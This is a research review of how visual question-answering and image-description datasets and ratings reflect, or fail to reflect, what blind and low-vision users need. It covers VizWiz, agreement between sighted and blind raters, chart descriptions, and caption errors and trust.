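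The VizWiz questions are still very different from those in datasets made only by sighted people. Zeng and colleagues compared VizWiz with VQA 2.0, then the standard dataset for visual question answering. VQA 2.0 used photos from the web, chosen to show at least one of 80 common kinds of object. Sighted workers wrote questions about these photos that were meant to stump a clever robot.

| Skill needed to answer | VizWiz | VQA 2.0 |
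|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Reading text | 45.3% | 5.7% |
| Recognising colour | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Counting | 1.5% | 16.6% |

Zeng and colleagues balanced their VQA 2.0 sample across types of question and answer, which may have raised the figure for counting questions. But they also cite an earlier figure of 12.3%, which is still eight times the VizWiz share. The questions are also worded differently. About 26% of VizWiz questions are some version of "What is this?", while a typical VQA 2.0 question, such as "Are these trains moving?", names something the asker must have seen in the picture.

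The difference between the datasets affected how well models performed. The systems that Gurari and colleagues tested scored about 0.14 on VizWiz after training on VQA 2.0 alone, and 0.47 after training on VizWiz. The difference is weaker evidence about whether sighted people can guess what blind people would ask, because nobody had asked the VQA 2.0 workers to try. When Salisbury and colleagues hid the image from sighted workers, those workers asked the same types of question as blind adults.

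### Captions written without the question

In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked workers to describe everything "that may be important to a person who is blind", which meant guessing what that was. The team collected five captions for each of 39,181 photos from the app, including 6,339 sent without a question. Workers saw the photo, the instructions and a box for the caption, and had to write at least eight words. They were told not to mention poor image quality, speculate about what people were thinking, or copy out all the text in the picture, though they could summarise important text. In total, 1,623 workers spent 3,736 hours on 195,905 captions, or a little over a minute on each.

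Workers could also mark a photo as too poor to describe. At least three of the five workers did so for 9% of photos, far below the share of questions that workers called unanswerable. Many photos must therefore be clear enough to caption but lack what the person asked about, such as an expiry date on the other side of the carton.

Most of the photos came with a question, so Gurari and colleagues could check whether the captions would have answered it. For 24,842 answerable questions, they searched each photo's five captions for the most popular of the ten crowd answers. At least one caption contained it 33% of the time. Exact matching misses answers that are worded differently, so one of the researchers also read 300 cases. In that reading, the captions contained the answer to 38% of the questions that were neither yes-or-no nor numerical. Such questions make up 95% of the answerable ones.

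Gurari and colleagues find this encouraging because it means people could often skip the question. But a reader normally gets one caption, not five, so the share that would answer the question is probably lower. Even when all five captions are counted, workers who were trying to include what mattered to a blind person left out what the photographer had asked about in roughly three cases out of five. The rule about text may be part of the reason, since 45% of answerable questions require reading. For example, the caption "a box of frozen lasagne with instructions" doesn't help someone who wants the cooking time.

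All the usable captions for an image serve as references, with no vote to pick a correct one, and automatic scores measure how closely a model's caption resembles them. Three captioning models trained on web photos scored 19 to 20 on one such measure, CIDEr, and 48 to 61 after training on VizWiz captions. This is a large improvement, but only in how closely the models' captions resemble those that sighted workers wrote.

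### Long answers judged by blind and sighted people

Some years later, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected blind people's opinions of answers to VizWiz questions for *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*. They picked 600 questions, 150 from each of Brady's four types, and hired 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people, collecting one detailed answer to each question. These describers averaged 3.9 minutes and 41 words per answer, compared with 36 seconds and 1.7 words for the original crowd workers. Six VLMs answered the same questions, which brought the dataset, VizWiz-LF, to 4,200 answers.

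The describers and the crowd often disagreed about whether a question could be answered at all. The crowd had marked 230 of the 600 as unanswerable, but the describers answered 99 of those. They also failed to answer 61 that the crowd had answered, often because they didn't recognise the object. The two therefore agreed on 440 questions, or 73%. (Huh and colleagues give 52% in their text, but their counts and their table of results both support 73%.)

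One of the disputed photos shows a spice cabinet and came with a request to name all the spices in it. Several crowd workers answered "unanswerable", which is strictly true because some jars have no visible label. The describer said so too, but then listed the spices they could make out: celery salt, oregano, seasoning mixes and pepper. "Unanswerable" in the 2018 dataset therefore partly reflects how much a hurried worker thought was worth saying. A one-word answer has no room for a partial list or for the guesses with warnings that describers often gave.

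Huh and colleagues first had eight blind or low-vision people compare the describers' long answers with the crowd's short ones. They preferred the long answer in 75% of comparisons and rated it 2.65 out of 3 for helpfulness, against 1.93 for the short one. They tended to prefer the short answer when the question was about one attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt. The long answers came from more experienced people who took six times as long, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. It still shows that these eight people usually wouldn't have chosen the answers used to score models.

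In the main study, 20 BLV people and 20 sighted people evaluated long answers written by the describers, by GPT-4V and by Google's Gemini. Each person ranked the three answers to each of 12 questions, then rated 36 answers for relevance, helpfulness, plausibility and fluency. Some evaluators in each group had only the question and answers. The other sighted evaluators also saw the photo, and rated correctness instead of plausibility. The other BLV evaluators also got a short description of the photo written by sighted crowd workers.

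All the groups ranked the describers and GPT-4V above Gemini, often because those answers were richer. A dataset that kept only the overall choice would show blind and sighted people agreeing. The separate ratings and the interviews show where they differed:

- BLV evaluators rated Gemini's short answers highest for relevance. They had little use for GPT-4V's extra details, such as the surroundings of a shirt when the question was about its colour, and were less forgiving of such details than sighted evaluators.
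- They found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive, unless the blur explained why it couldn't answer. This supports the rule against mentioning image quality in the 2020 captions, with an exception that the rule didn't allow.
- BLV evaluators found all three sources plausible, with an average of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted evaluators who could see the photo marked Gemini down for mistakes.

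The last difference comes mainly from access to the photo, and a sighted person without it would also miss many errors. But Huh and colleagues conclude that even with the photo hidden, sighted evaluators' ratings were not a strong proxy for BLV preferences, since BLV evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible and extra details less relevant than sighted evaluators did.

The samples are small. Sixteen of the 20 BLV participants had been blind or visually impaired from birth, so the findings may not hold for people who lost their sight later. The models are also out of date. The contrast between the overall rankings and the relevance ratings is more likely to hold for newer models, because it depends on what the evaluators had to judge rather than on which models generated the answers.

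### What a high score leaves open

Huh and colleagues also scored the long answers against the crowd's short ones, using GPT-4 to judge whether they matched. GPT-4V scored 0.68, the professional describers 0.60 and Gemini 0.46. Gemini came last, as it did with the evaluators, but the describers also came below GPT-4V, at least partly because they had answered questions that the crowd marked as unanswerable. Measures that count shared words work much worse for long answers. On one of them, ROUGE, GPT-4V scored 0.04 against the short references and Gemini 0.19, the reverse of the order people preferred.

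Much more capable models have since replaced these, but a higher score today would still mean closer agreement with the same crowd answers. Newer datasets use video from blind people's point of view. However, *PAVE* (2026), a paper on training models to suit the preferences of blind and low-vision users, observes that datasets and models in this area are still designed mainly for factual agreement and neglect differences in how people want information conveyed.

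The questions are also old. They date from roughly 2011 to 2015, when people took single photos with the phones of the time and knew that a human might answer. In Brady's sample, only 18% of photos were free of blur, bad lighting, bad framing and obstructions. Today's users have better cameras and can ask follow-up questions. VizWiz still has an advantage over datasets of model-generated requests, because its questions came from people who needed the answers or at least wanted to see whether the app could give them.

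Each item in the dataset is one photo with one question, without what happened before or after. Brady and colleagues describe a user who photographed a frozen meal and asked, "How do I cook this?" One worker replied that the box was mostly out of the frame. Another said the instructions were probably on the other side. After more than ten minutes and several photos, the user learned to heat the oven to 400 degrees, cover the edges with foil and cook the meal for 70 minutes. Under the dataset's rules, the expected answer to the first photos would be "unanswerable", and a model that suggested turning the box over would probably score zero.

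## How closely sighted and blind ratings of the same description agree

Huh and colleagues compared the average ratings that blind and sighted people gave to three sources of answers, but two groups can give a source the same average and still disagree about many individual texts. Anyone using sighted ratings as preference labels needs to know how often the groups agree about a particular text. Kreiss and colleagues studied this for descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles, and Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, for descriptions of charts.

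### Ratings of image descriptions

Kreiss and colleagues paired each of 18 images with the opening paragraphs of three Wikipedia articles, from a set of 17. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared in the articles on building material, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions for these pairs, averaging 25 words. Nobody told them what to include, but before submitting a description they saw it in place of the image and could change it.

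Fifty-nine sighted people then rated descriptions from 1 to 5 on five questions: how good the description was overall, how well it helped them imagine the image, how well it captured relevant information, how much irrelevant information it added, and how well the image fitted the article. They answered all five with the image hidden, then answered all but the question about imagining it again with the image shown. Sixteen BLV people rated the 68 descriptions with the most sighted ratings, and four of them rated each description. One of the 16 had low vision, and the others were totally blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light.

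Kreiss and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each description and correlated the averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that one group's averages perfectly predict the other's, and 0 that they don't help predict them at all. They found statistically significant correlations of about 0.5 for overall quality, imaginability and irrelevance, and above 0.6 for relevance. For how well the image fitted the article, the correlation was 0.82 before the sighted raters saw the image and 0.67 after.

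The 0.82 is the least useful of these figures to a developer, because the question asked how well the image fits the article rather than how good the description is. Both groups judged the fit from the same description. The sighted raters then saw the image, and some changed their minds.

On the other questions, seeing the image lowered the correlations by only about 0.02, according to the description of the results figure in the paper's accessible version. *ContextRef* (2023), a later benchmark for automatic metrics, cites the same study as finding slightly higher correlations after raters saw the image. With 68 descriptions, a difference of 0.02 in either direction is meaningless. The design may also have kept the difference small, because sighted raters could see their earlier answers when they rated a description again, which made it easier to leave those answers unchanged.

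Kreiss and colleagues call the correlations encouraging. They treat the BLV ratings as the main evidence of what makes a description accessible, but say they also collected sighted ratings because sighted people can check whether a description is true, and because sighted people write most descriptions, so it helps to know what they consider a good one. The two groups' overall ratings also seem to depend on similar factors. Imaginability and relevance predicted BLV raters' overall scores about equally well, and both mattered to sighted raters too.

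This is a good argument for using sighted ratings alongside blind ones. *ContextRef* went further and used nearly the same questions with sighted raters only, and it mentions the correlation between the two groups as support for doing so. Whether a correlation of 0.5 is high enough to justify this depends on what it means for individual choices and how much of the disagreement is noise.

### Length and detail

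BLV raters tended to give longer descriptions higher overall scores, and length explained 15% of the variation in those scores (a correlation of 0.39). Sighted raters' overall scores showed no significant correlation with length. Both groups thought longer descriptions contained more irrelevant information, but the link was stronger for sighted raters (a correlation of −0.47 with length, against −0.28 for BLV raters, where lower scores mean more irrelevant information). BLV raters seem to have preferred longer descriptions even though they noticed some irrelevant information in them.

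But a correlation that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. With 68 descriptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.27 about four times in ten. *ContextRef* found a correlation of 0.27 among sighted raters, using 768 annotations of 204 descriptions written by Wikipedia editors, and suggests that its larger sample explains the conflict. The two studies also used different descriptions, so the comparison isn't exact. BLV raters probably care more about length than sighted raters do, but sighted raters seem to care about it too.

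Length may also be a proxy for detail. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) separated the two. A model lengthened short captions in two ways, either by adding facts from other people's captions of the same image or by saying the same thing in more words. For a photo of three girls playing a video game, the first method added that they were young, sat next to each other and were using Nintendo Wii controllers with wheels. The second produced a sentence about a total of three girls engaged in the activity of playing a video game. Thirty people saw images with pairs of descriptions and chose the one they preferred. When the two were about equally long, they reliably chose the description with added facts over the one that was only wordier.

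Those 30 people could see the images, so the experiment doesn't show what blind readers would choose, but it does suggest a reason for the BLV raters' preference in the 2022 study. Among the captions Kapur and colleagues tested, longer ones tended to be more specific when people wrote them, but not when a model did. A developer who rewarded length because blind raters had liked long descriptions could end up with a model that adds words without adding information.

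By contrast, the BLV evaluators in Huh and colleagues' study found extra details of little use. This may be because they were judging answers to a specific question, so details about anything else were unhelpful, whereas a 25-word description in an encyclopedia article doesn't answer a question and may leave out a lot that the reader would like to know. Huh and colleagues also found that extensive detail made answers seem more correct to BLV evaluators. Some of the preference for length could therefore come from misplaced trust, which would be a poor reason to train a model to write more.

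### Rankings of chart descriptions

Lundgard and Satyanarayan studied what a description of a chart should contain. They had 120 people describe charts, sorted the resulting 2,147 sentences, and arrived at four levels of content. A bar chart in their *Corpus Summary and Evaluation Materials* of births by caesarean section in different income groups shows how the levels differ.

| Level | Content | Example |
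|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | A vertical bar chart with percentages on one axis and five income groups on the other |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | The richest group has the highest share (31.7%) and the poorest the lowest (4.1%) |
| 3 | Overall patterns | The richer people are, the more likely they are to have a caesarean |
| 4 | Context and explanation | Richer people may be able to afford better health care |

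Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank four descriptions of the same chart by how useful they would be. Each description contained only one level of content. Each blind reader ranked descriptions of all 15 charts and each sighted reader ranked descriptions of five, so each chart got 30 rankings from each group. The readers decided for themselves what "useful" meant.

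Blind readers found Levels 2 and 3 the most useful and Levels 1 and 4 the least. Sighted readers ranked Levels 3 and 4 highest, then Level 2, then Level 1. A Friedman test, which checks whether some items consistently rank higher than others, gave p < 0.001 for each group. Lundgard and Satyanarayan then compared the levels in pairs with Nemenyi's test, a standard follow-up. The table shows which of two descriptions these results imply each group would choose.

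| Pair | Blind readers prefer | Sighted readers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Level 1 or 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Level 1 or 4 | No clear preference (p = 0.32) | Level 4 |
| Level 2 or 3 | No clear preference (p = 0.15) | Level 3 |
| Level 2 or 4 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 | No clear preference (p = 0.06) |

The groups clearly agree on two of the six pairs and clearly disagree on one. On the other three, only one group has a clear preference. (The blind group's 450 rankings came from just 30 people, so if the tests treated them as independent, the p-values are too small.)

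The readers' comments fit the rankings. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers insisted that a description shouldn't contain the writer's interpretation or outside context, and one wanted "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Of the 90 sighted readers, 37 took the opposite view and only four said it should be left out. One sighted reader found "a description that tells a story using the data" extremely useful.

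The sighted readers could see the charts, while the blind readers were told that the chart was inaccessible and that they couldn't get the raw data. A sentence saying which bar is highest adds little for someone who can see the chart, whereas an explanation tells them something new. The same person might rank the levels differently with the chart hidden, so the study can't show that blind and sighted people have different tastes in chart descriptions. It does reveal a risk in the usual way of collecting labels, because sighted raters normally have the image in front of them and may undervalue sentences that describe what they can already see.

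The Level 4 descriptions were also rather weak. Lundgard and Satyanarayan compiled them from sentences written by crowd workers, many of whom were guessing. One worker attributed a high rate of teenage pregnancy in rural areas to a possible lack of education or entertainment there, and another attributed a rise in Google's share price to YouTube, "possibly". Blind readers might be happier with an explanation from the researcher who made the chart. Readers also had to rank each level alone, although 12 of the 30 blind readers said the most useful description would combine several. The rankings don't mean that a full description should omit the axes, because although Level 1 came last most often, blind readers still put it first in 101 of 450 rankings, and sighted readers in 87.

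### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated either study directly. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that blind and visually impaired readers often consider Level 4 the least useful, but its source is the 2021 paper, so this is not independent evidence. The finding for sighted readers has some separate support. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Stokes and colleagues in which readers preferred Levels 3 and 4.

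Interviews with scientists complicate the result for blind readers. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), blind, low-vision and sighted scientists used AI to ask about research papers. One blind or low-vision scientist wanted a figure's interpretation first, to build a mental picture, and then a description of its appearance. Others in this group wanted to know a figure's scientific significance to have common ground with sighted collaborators. Some sighted scientists were also frustrated with AI that recited the colours of the bars. These findings don't contradict the rankings outright, because an interpretation could belong to Level 3 or Level 4. But a scientist reading a paper to discuss it with colleagues has more use for interpretation than someone reading a chart in a newspaper.

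### From a correlation to a choice between two descriptions

For preference labels, the more useful number is how often the two groups would choose the same text. Suppose that the groups' scores for a collection of descriptions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. (This $r$ is a correlation, unlike the reward scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ in the Bradley-Terry model.) For two descriptions drawn at random from the collection,

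$$P(\text{same winner}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

Each group measures the gap between the two descriptions' scores on its own scale, and the groups pick the same winner when their gaps have the same sign. The two gaps also have correlation $r$. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ behave like the shadows that an arrow, pointing in a random direction on a flat surface, casts on two lines that cross at an angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $r$. The shadows fall on opposite sides of zero for a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of directions, so the signs match with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. Since $\theta = \pi/2 - \arcsin(r)$, this probability equals $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. When $r$ is 0.5, $\arcsin(r)$ is $\pi/6$ and the probability is two thirds.

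| Question in the 2022 study | Correlation | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, imaginability, irrelevance | about 0.5 | 67% |
| Relevance | just above 0.6 | just above 70% |
| Fit, image shown to sighted raters | 0.67 | 73% |
| Fit, image hidden | 0.82 | 81% |

Chance alone would produce agreement on 50% of pairs, so a correlation of 0.5 is only a third of the way from chance to complete agreement. With 68 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0.30 to 0.66, which corresponds to agreement on about 60% to 73% of pairs. The true uncertainty is greater because the descriptions share images and raters.

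An agreement rate of two in three may be too optimistic for the pairs that developers collect. The descriptions in the 2022 study ranged from very poor to very good and covered different images, which makes agreement easier. A preference pair usually contains two descriptions of one image, often from the same model, and the difference in quality is smaller. Suppose half the variance in each group's scores comes from quality that both groups recognise and half from everything else, which gives a correlation of 0.5. If the descriptions in a new collection differ only half as much in shared quality, the variance from that source falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. The correlation becomes $0.125/(0.125 + 0.5) = 0.2$, and the groups pick the same winner 56% of the time.

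### Noisy ratings and the missing benchmark

Two in three may also be too pessimistic, because noise in the ratings lowers the correlation between the groups even if their underlying opinions are identical. The blind score for each description is an average of four people's ratings, and four other blind people would have produced a different average. Sighted scores vary in the same way, and online crowds add careless answers. *ContextRef* excluded 190 of its 358 participants for failing an attention check. A coarse scale can also add noise. *VideoA11y* (2025), a study of video descriptions, switched from a five-point to a ten-point scale after BLV people who tried the five-point scale said it couldn't capture the differences they noticed.

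The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_S\,R_B}}, \qquad R = \frac{kc}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

The reliability $R$ is the expected correlation between a panel's average scores and the average scores of a new panel of the same size from the same group. $R_S$ is the reliability for sighted raters and $R_B$ for blind raters. $R$ depends on the number of raters per description, $k$, and on the correlation $c$ between the scores of two individual raters from the group.

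For example, suppose two raters from the same group, blind or sighted, correlate at 0.3, and four people from each group rate every description. Each panel's reliability is $4 \times 0.3 / (1 + 3 \times 0.3) = 0.63$, and the corrected correlation is $0.5/0.63 = 0.79$. Very large panels of sighted and blind people would then pick the same winner for 79% of random pairs instead of 67%.

Kreiss and colleagues don't report how well their blind raters agreed with one another, so the value of 0.3 is invented. The next table shows how much the results depend on it. Each row uses the observed correlation of 0.5 and the same assumptions about the sighted raters. The last two columns are for individual raters, since a preference label often comes from one person.

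| Correlation between two blind raters | Reliability of four raters' average | Corrected correlation between groups | One sighted and one blind rater pick the same winner | Two blind raters pick the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 58% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 63% | 75% |

In the top row, the groups agree completely and all the apparent disagreement is noise, so a sighted rater predicts a blind person's choice as well as another blind person does. In the bottom row, blind raters agree with each other three times in four and a sighted rater agrees with them much less often, so replacing blind raters with sighted ones makes the labels a less accurate record of what blind people prefer. The published correlation of 0.5 is the same in both cases. Agreement among blind raters is therefore the right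 benchmark, rather than 100%, because a sighted person can't reasonably be expected to predict a blind person's choices better than other blind people can.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With a reliability of 0.63, the confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.66 becomes an interval from 0.47 to more than 1. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the upper limit means only that complete agreement can't be ruled out. The corrected figure can show how well sighted raters predict the average blind opinion, but the correction treats lasting differences in taste between blind people, such as always wanting short descriptions, as noise even though they aren't mistakes.

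Evidence on the benchmark is scarce. Lundgard and Satyanarayan noticed that blind readers agreed with each other less than sighted readers did, but didn't report a single number for it. For audio description, *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.654 for its eight sighted raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It gives no score for its seven BLV participants, who each rated four randomly chosen videos, so there was probably little overlap to calculate one from. The 2022 study has four blind ratings for every description, and Kreiss and colleagues released their data, so somebody could calculate agreement among blind raters without recruiting anyone.

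### Random and consistent disagreement

Averaging ratings from more sighted raters can reduce random disagreement with blind raters, but it can't remove a consistent difference, such as sighted raters caring less about length or more about commentary.

The formula for pairs also shows roughly how much length matters. With a correlation of 0.39 between length and score, the BLV raters would score the longer of two random descriptions higher about 63% of the time. Sighted raters would do so 50% of the time if they ignored length, or 59% with the correlation of 0.27 from *ContextRef*. If a sighted panel ignored length but otherwise matched the BLV panel's scores, the correlation between the panels would be $\sqrt{1 - 0.152} = 0.92$, and they would pick the same winner for 87% of pairs. So length can account for only a small part of the gap between 0.5 and 1. The rest is noise or differences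 that nobody has identified yet.

A small consistent difference can still matter because it is concentrated in certain pairs. When one description is two standard deviations longer than the other, the BLV panel would choose the longer one about 73% of the time, while a panel that ignored length would split evenly. These are the pairs that matter to a developer deciding how long a model's descriptions should be.

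The chart study has the clearest case of consistent disagreement between sighted and blind raters. The rankings didn't vary significantly with the chart's type, topic or difficulty. Overall agreement could still look high if most pairs in a dataset compared Level 3 with Level 1, because both groups would usually choose the same text. But from the few pairs with Level 4, a model would learn to add the commentary that most of the blind readers objected to.

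Researchers can look for such differences by subtracting one group's average score for each description from the other's, and checking whether the result varies with length, level of content or any other measurable feature. Purely random disagreement would show no pattern. This method needs far fewer ratings from blind users than labelling a whole dataset, but researchers have to think of the right feature to check.

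## Errors and trust when the user cannot see the image

Blind and sighted raters can both tell whether a description is long or adds commentary, but it is much harder for a rater who cannot see the image to tell whether the description is true. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Kapil Garg and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a blind person's blurry photo of a can of light red kidney beans. The model described a can of Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. A sighted rater with the photo could reject this description in seconds, but a blind person relying on it in the kitchen might discover the error only after opening the can.

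A wrong description harms the blind user, who often can't check it, rather than the sighted rater, who can. Labels from either group can therefore mislead a developer. Blind raters may prefer a description that is fluent but false, and sighted raters may overlook an omission, like the sculpture missing from the description of the gazebo. One blind person in Garg's study complained of getting every detail about a lipstick except the name of its colour. A sighted rater who could read that name on the tube might well call the same description accurate and complete.

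### Wrong captions on Twitter

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2016), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with captions generated by Microsoft's software. Four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that this could happen, and some captions began with a phrase such as "I'm not really confident".

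In one tweet, the New York Times asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The image showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with his arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant supposed that the tennis player might be gay, and another expected the article to explain the racquet. Participants tended to invent a connection between the caption and the tweet instead of doubting the caption. Asking people how much they trust captions can miss this behavior. A third participant said she only half trusted captions and normally checked a photo with her daughter before sharing it, but she also said she would probably have shared a photo of Hillary Clinton, believing it showed a skateboarder.

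The team then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, assigning each at random to one way of expressing the software's confidence. Some heard how likely a caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Within each group, some heard percentages and others heard phrases such as "I'm really confident". Percentages and phrases made no significant difference, but stressing the chance of error did:

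| Captions | Measure | Stressing the chance of being right | Stressing the chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't fit the tweet | Trust (1 to 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Didn't fit the tweet | Helped to understand the image (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Fitted the tweet | Helped to understand the image (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Random assignment makes this decent evidence that wording matters, but the effects are small, and the significance tests seem to count each person's four ratings as if they came from four people. The method also works only if the software gives low confidence scores to descriptions that might be wrong. It gave a score of 98% to a description of a horse in a green field when the photo showed an alligator on a golf course. As a result, some of the people who were supposed to hear about possible errors were told "There's no way I'm wrong about this" instead.

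These results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of accuracy. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent models describe images about as well as people do. They still make some mistakes, such as taking a wall lamp for a second gun. Rarer and more plausible errors are harder to catch because they give the reader less reason to doubt the description than a tennis racquet in a story about Italy does.

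### The errors that users notice

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images. More than 80% had a university degree. About 69% said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a food label, and more than 45% said so for a medication label, even though several of the tools carry warnings against this. When safety mattered most, 54% leaned towards asking a sighted person. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% preferred AI, partly because they found some things embarrassing to discuss with another person. People can therefore forgo a sighted check for privacy in situations where they badly need a correct answer. Respondents reported mistakes that included an app identifying a pregnancy test as a pen.

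Respondents rated how often they encountered different kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). They rated accurate captions that lacked critical information as the most frequent, at 3.82, and completely made-up captions as the least frequent, at 2.66. This order may partly reflect which errors people can notice. Someone who wants to know the flavour of a yogurt can tell at once that the caption doesn't mention it, but has to taste the yogurt to find out that a caption gave the wrong flavour.

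Some respondents discovered errors later. An app identified one respondent's lotion but got the variety wrong, and she didn't know it had left a white cast on her skin until somebody told her. Another became suspicious when a course of medicine seemed to be lasting too long, and called the pharmacy. A third respondent's app mistook canned pears for canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. The survey doesn't capture errors that nobody discovered, and more than half of respondents said they rarely, if ever, checked product captions with a sighted person.

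### Accuracy on clear and faulty photos

Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos from VizWiz, counting errors whether or not anyone had noticed them. 729 of the photos had no faults, and in the other 1,130 at least four of five crowd workers had seen a problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Four researchers wrote down the product, brand and variety in each photo, because blind people had said they wanted such details, and discarded photos they couldn't identify with confidence. They then judged all 7,436 captions by hand, counting a caption as correct only if it got all three details right.

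The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B.

| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
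| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any fault (including others) | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The researchers also used regressions to separate the effects of the faults. For GPT-4.1, blur on its own cut the odds of a correct caption by 94%, from about 60 to 1 on a clean photo to nearly 4 to 1, which is still an accuracy of 79%. Rotation did the least damage to GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama but the most to Molmo. A curved label made no significant difference overall, although respondents had complained about tins and eye-drop bottles.

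These figures may be too optimistic about everyday use, because the researchers left out photos they couldn't identify themselves. They are pessimistic in another way, because a caption that merely omitted "chewy" from the name of a sweet counted as incorrect. Newer models have replaced all four and would probably do better.

The counts also show why the cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. Suppose a correct caption is worth $b$ to the user, a false one costs $c$, and an admission that the model can't tell is worth nothing either way. If the model is right with probability $p$ and the user can't detect its errors, an answer is better than no answer, on average, when

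$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{c}{b} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On clean photos, GPT-4.1 got 718 captions right and 11 wrong, so an answer is worth having unless an error does more than 65 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. On faulty photos it got 846 right and 284 wrong, which lowers the limit to about 3. For photos with all three faults, the limit is 1.75. These limits are lower than they should be because they count every incorrect caption as false. Getting the wrong flavour of soup may fall within the limit, but giving peaches to someone allergic to them is far outside it. Sighted raters can help estimate $p$ by checking captions against photos, but only the user knows $b$ and $c$. Labelling both errors "wrong" doesn't record how much more harmful the peaches are.

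### "Trained by non-disabled people"

The title of Garg's paper comes from the end of the survey, where respondents could tell developers whatever they wanted. One said that the models behind these tools are typically "trained by non-disabled people" and show an implicit bias towards disabled people.

The test partly supports this. The best models did very well on clean photos and much worse on the kind blind people often take, and Garg and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly from sharp pictures. But the researchers compared photos, not the people who train models, and teams with or without blind developers could collect blurry photos or neglect them. The results better support the conclusion that developers optimised the models for photos unlike many that blind users take.

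The researchers acknowledge that they were all sighted. The survey of blind people helped them decide what a caption had to contain, and they used their own sight to judge whether it was correct. This worked for product, brand and variety. Respondents also wanted expiry dates and ingredients. The researchers couldn't read these reliably in the photos and left them out, so a test built around blind people's needs covered only those that sighted people could verify.

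### Trust in AI assistants

The two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded what an assistant told people and how much they trusted it. The assistant's opening descriptions were free of false content in 92% of entries, but 122 of the 549 answerable follow-up questions (22%) got a reply containing something false. For questions about text, the figure was 54 of 156 (35%). The errors included wrong cooking times and wrong medicine dosages, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

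Trust averaged 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries (6%) received one of the two lowest trust ratings. These low ratings usually came from people who could check the answer. In one case, the app reported no visible mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend nearby could see some. Similarly, a participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after a wrong seat number caused confusion while boarding a plane.

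The 22% and the 6% aren't directly comparable, since participants rated trust once per entry but could ask several questions in each. Still, the pattern suggests that many false answers got respectable ratings because nobody noticed they were false. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to avoid mistakes that users can detect, but would do much less to discourage other mistakes.

General caution doesn't solve this. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), an earlier report from the same project, quotes a participant who, as a personal policy, "never fully trusted the app." Such caution might stop someone from taking an unidentified pill, but it can't help them determine which of two dosages is correct. Avoiding AI altogether would prevent such errors, but most of the visually impaired people surveyed for *Evaluating Multimodal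 Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) would use it as a visual assistant, though some were reluctant.

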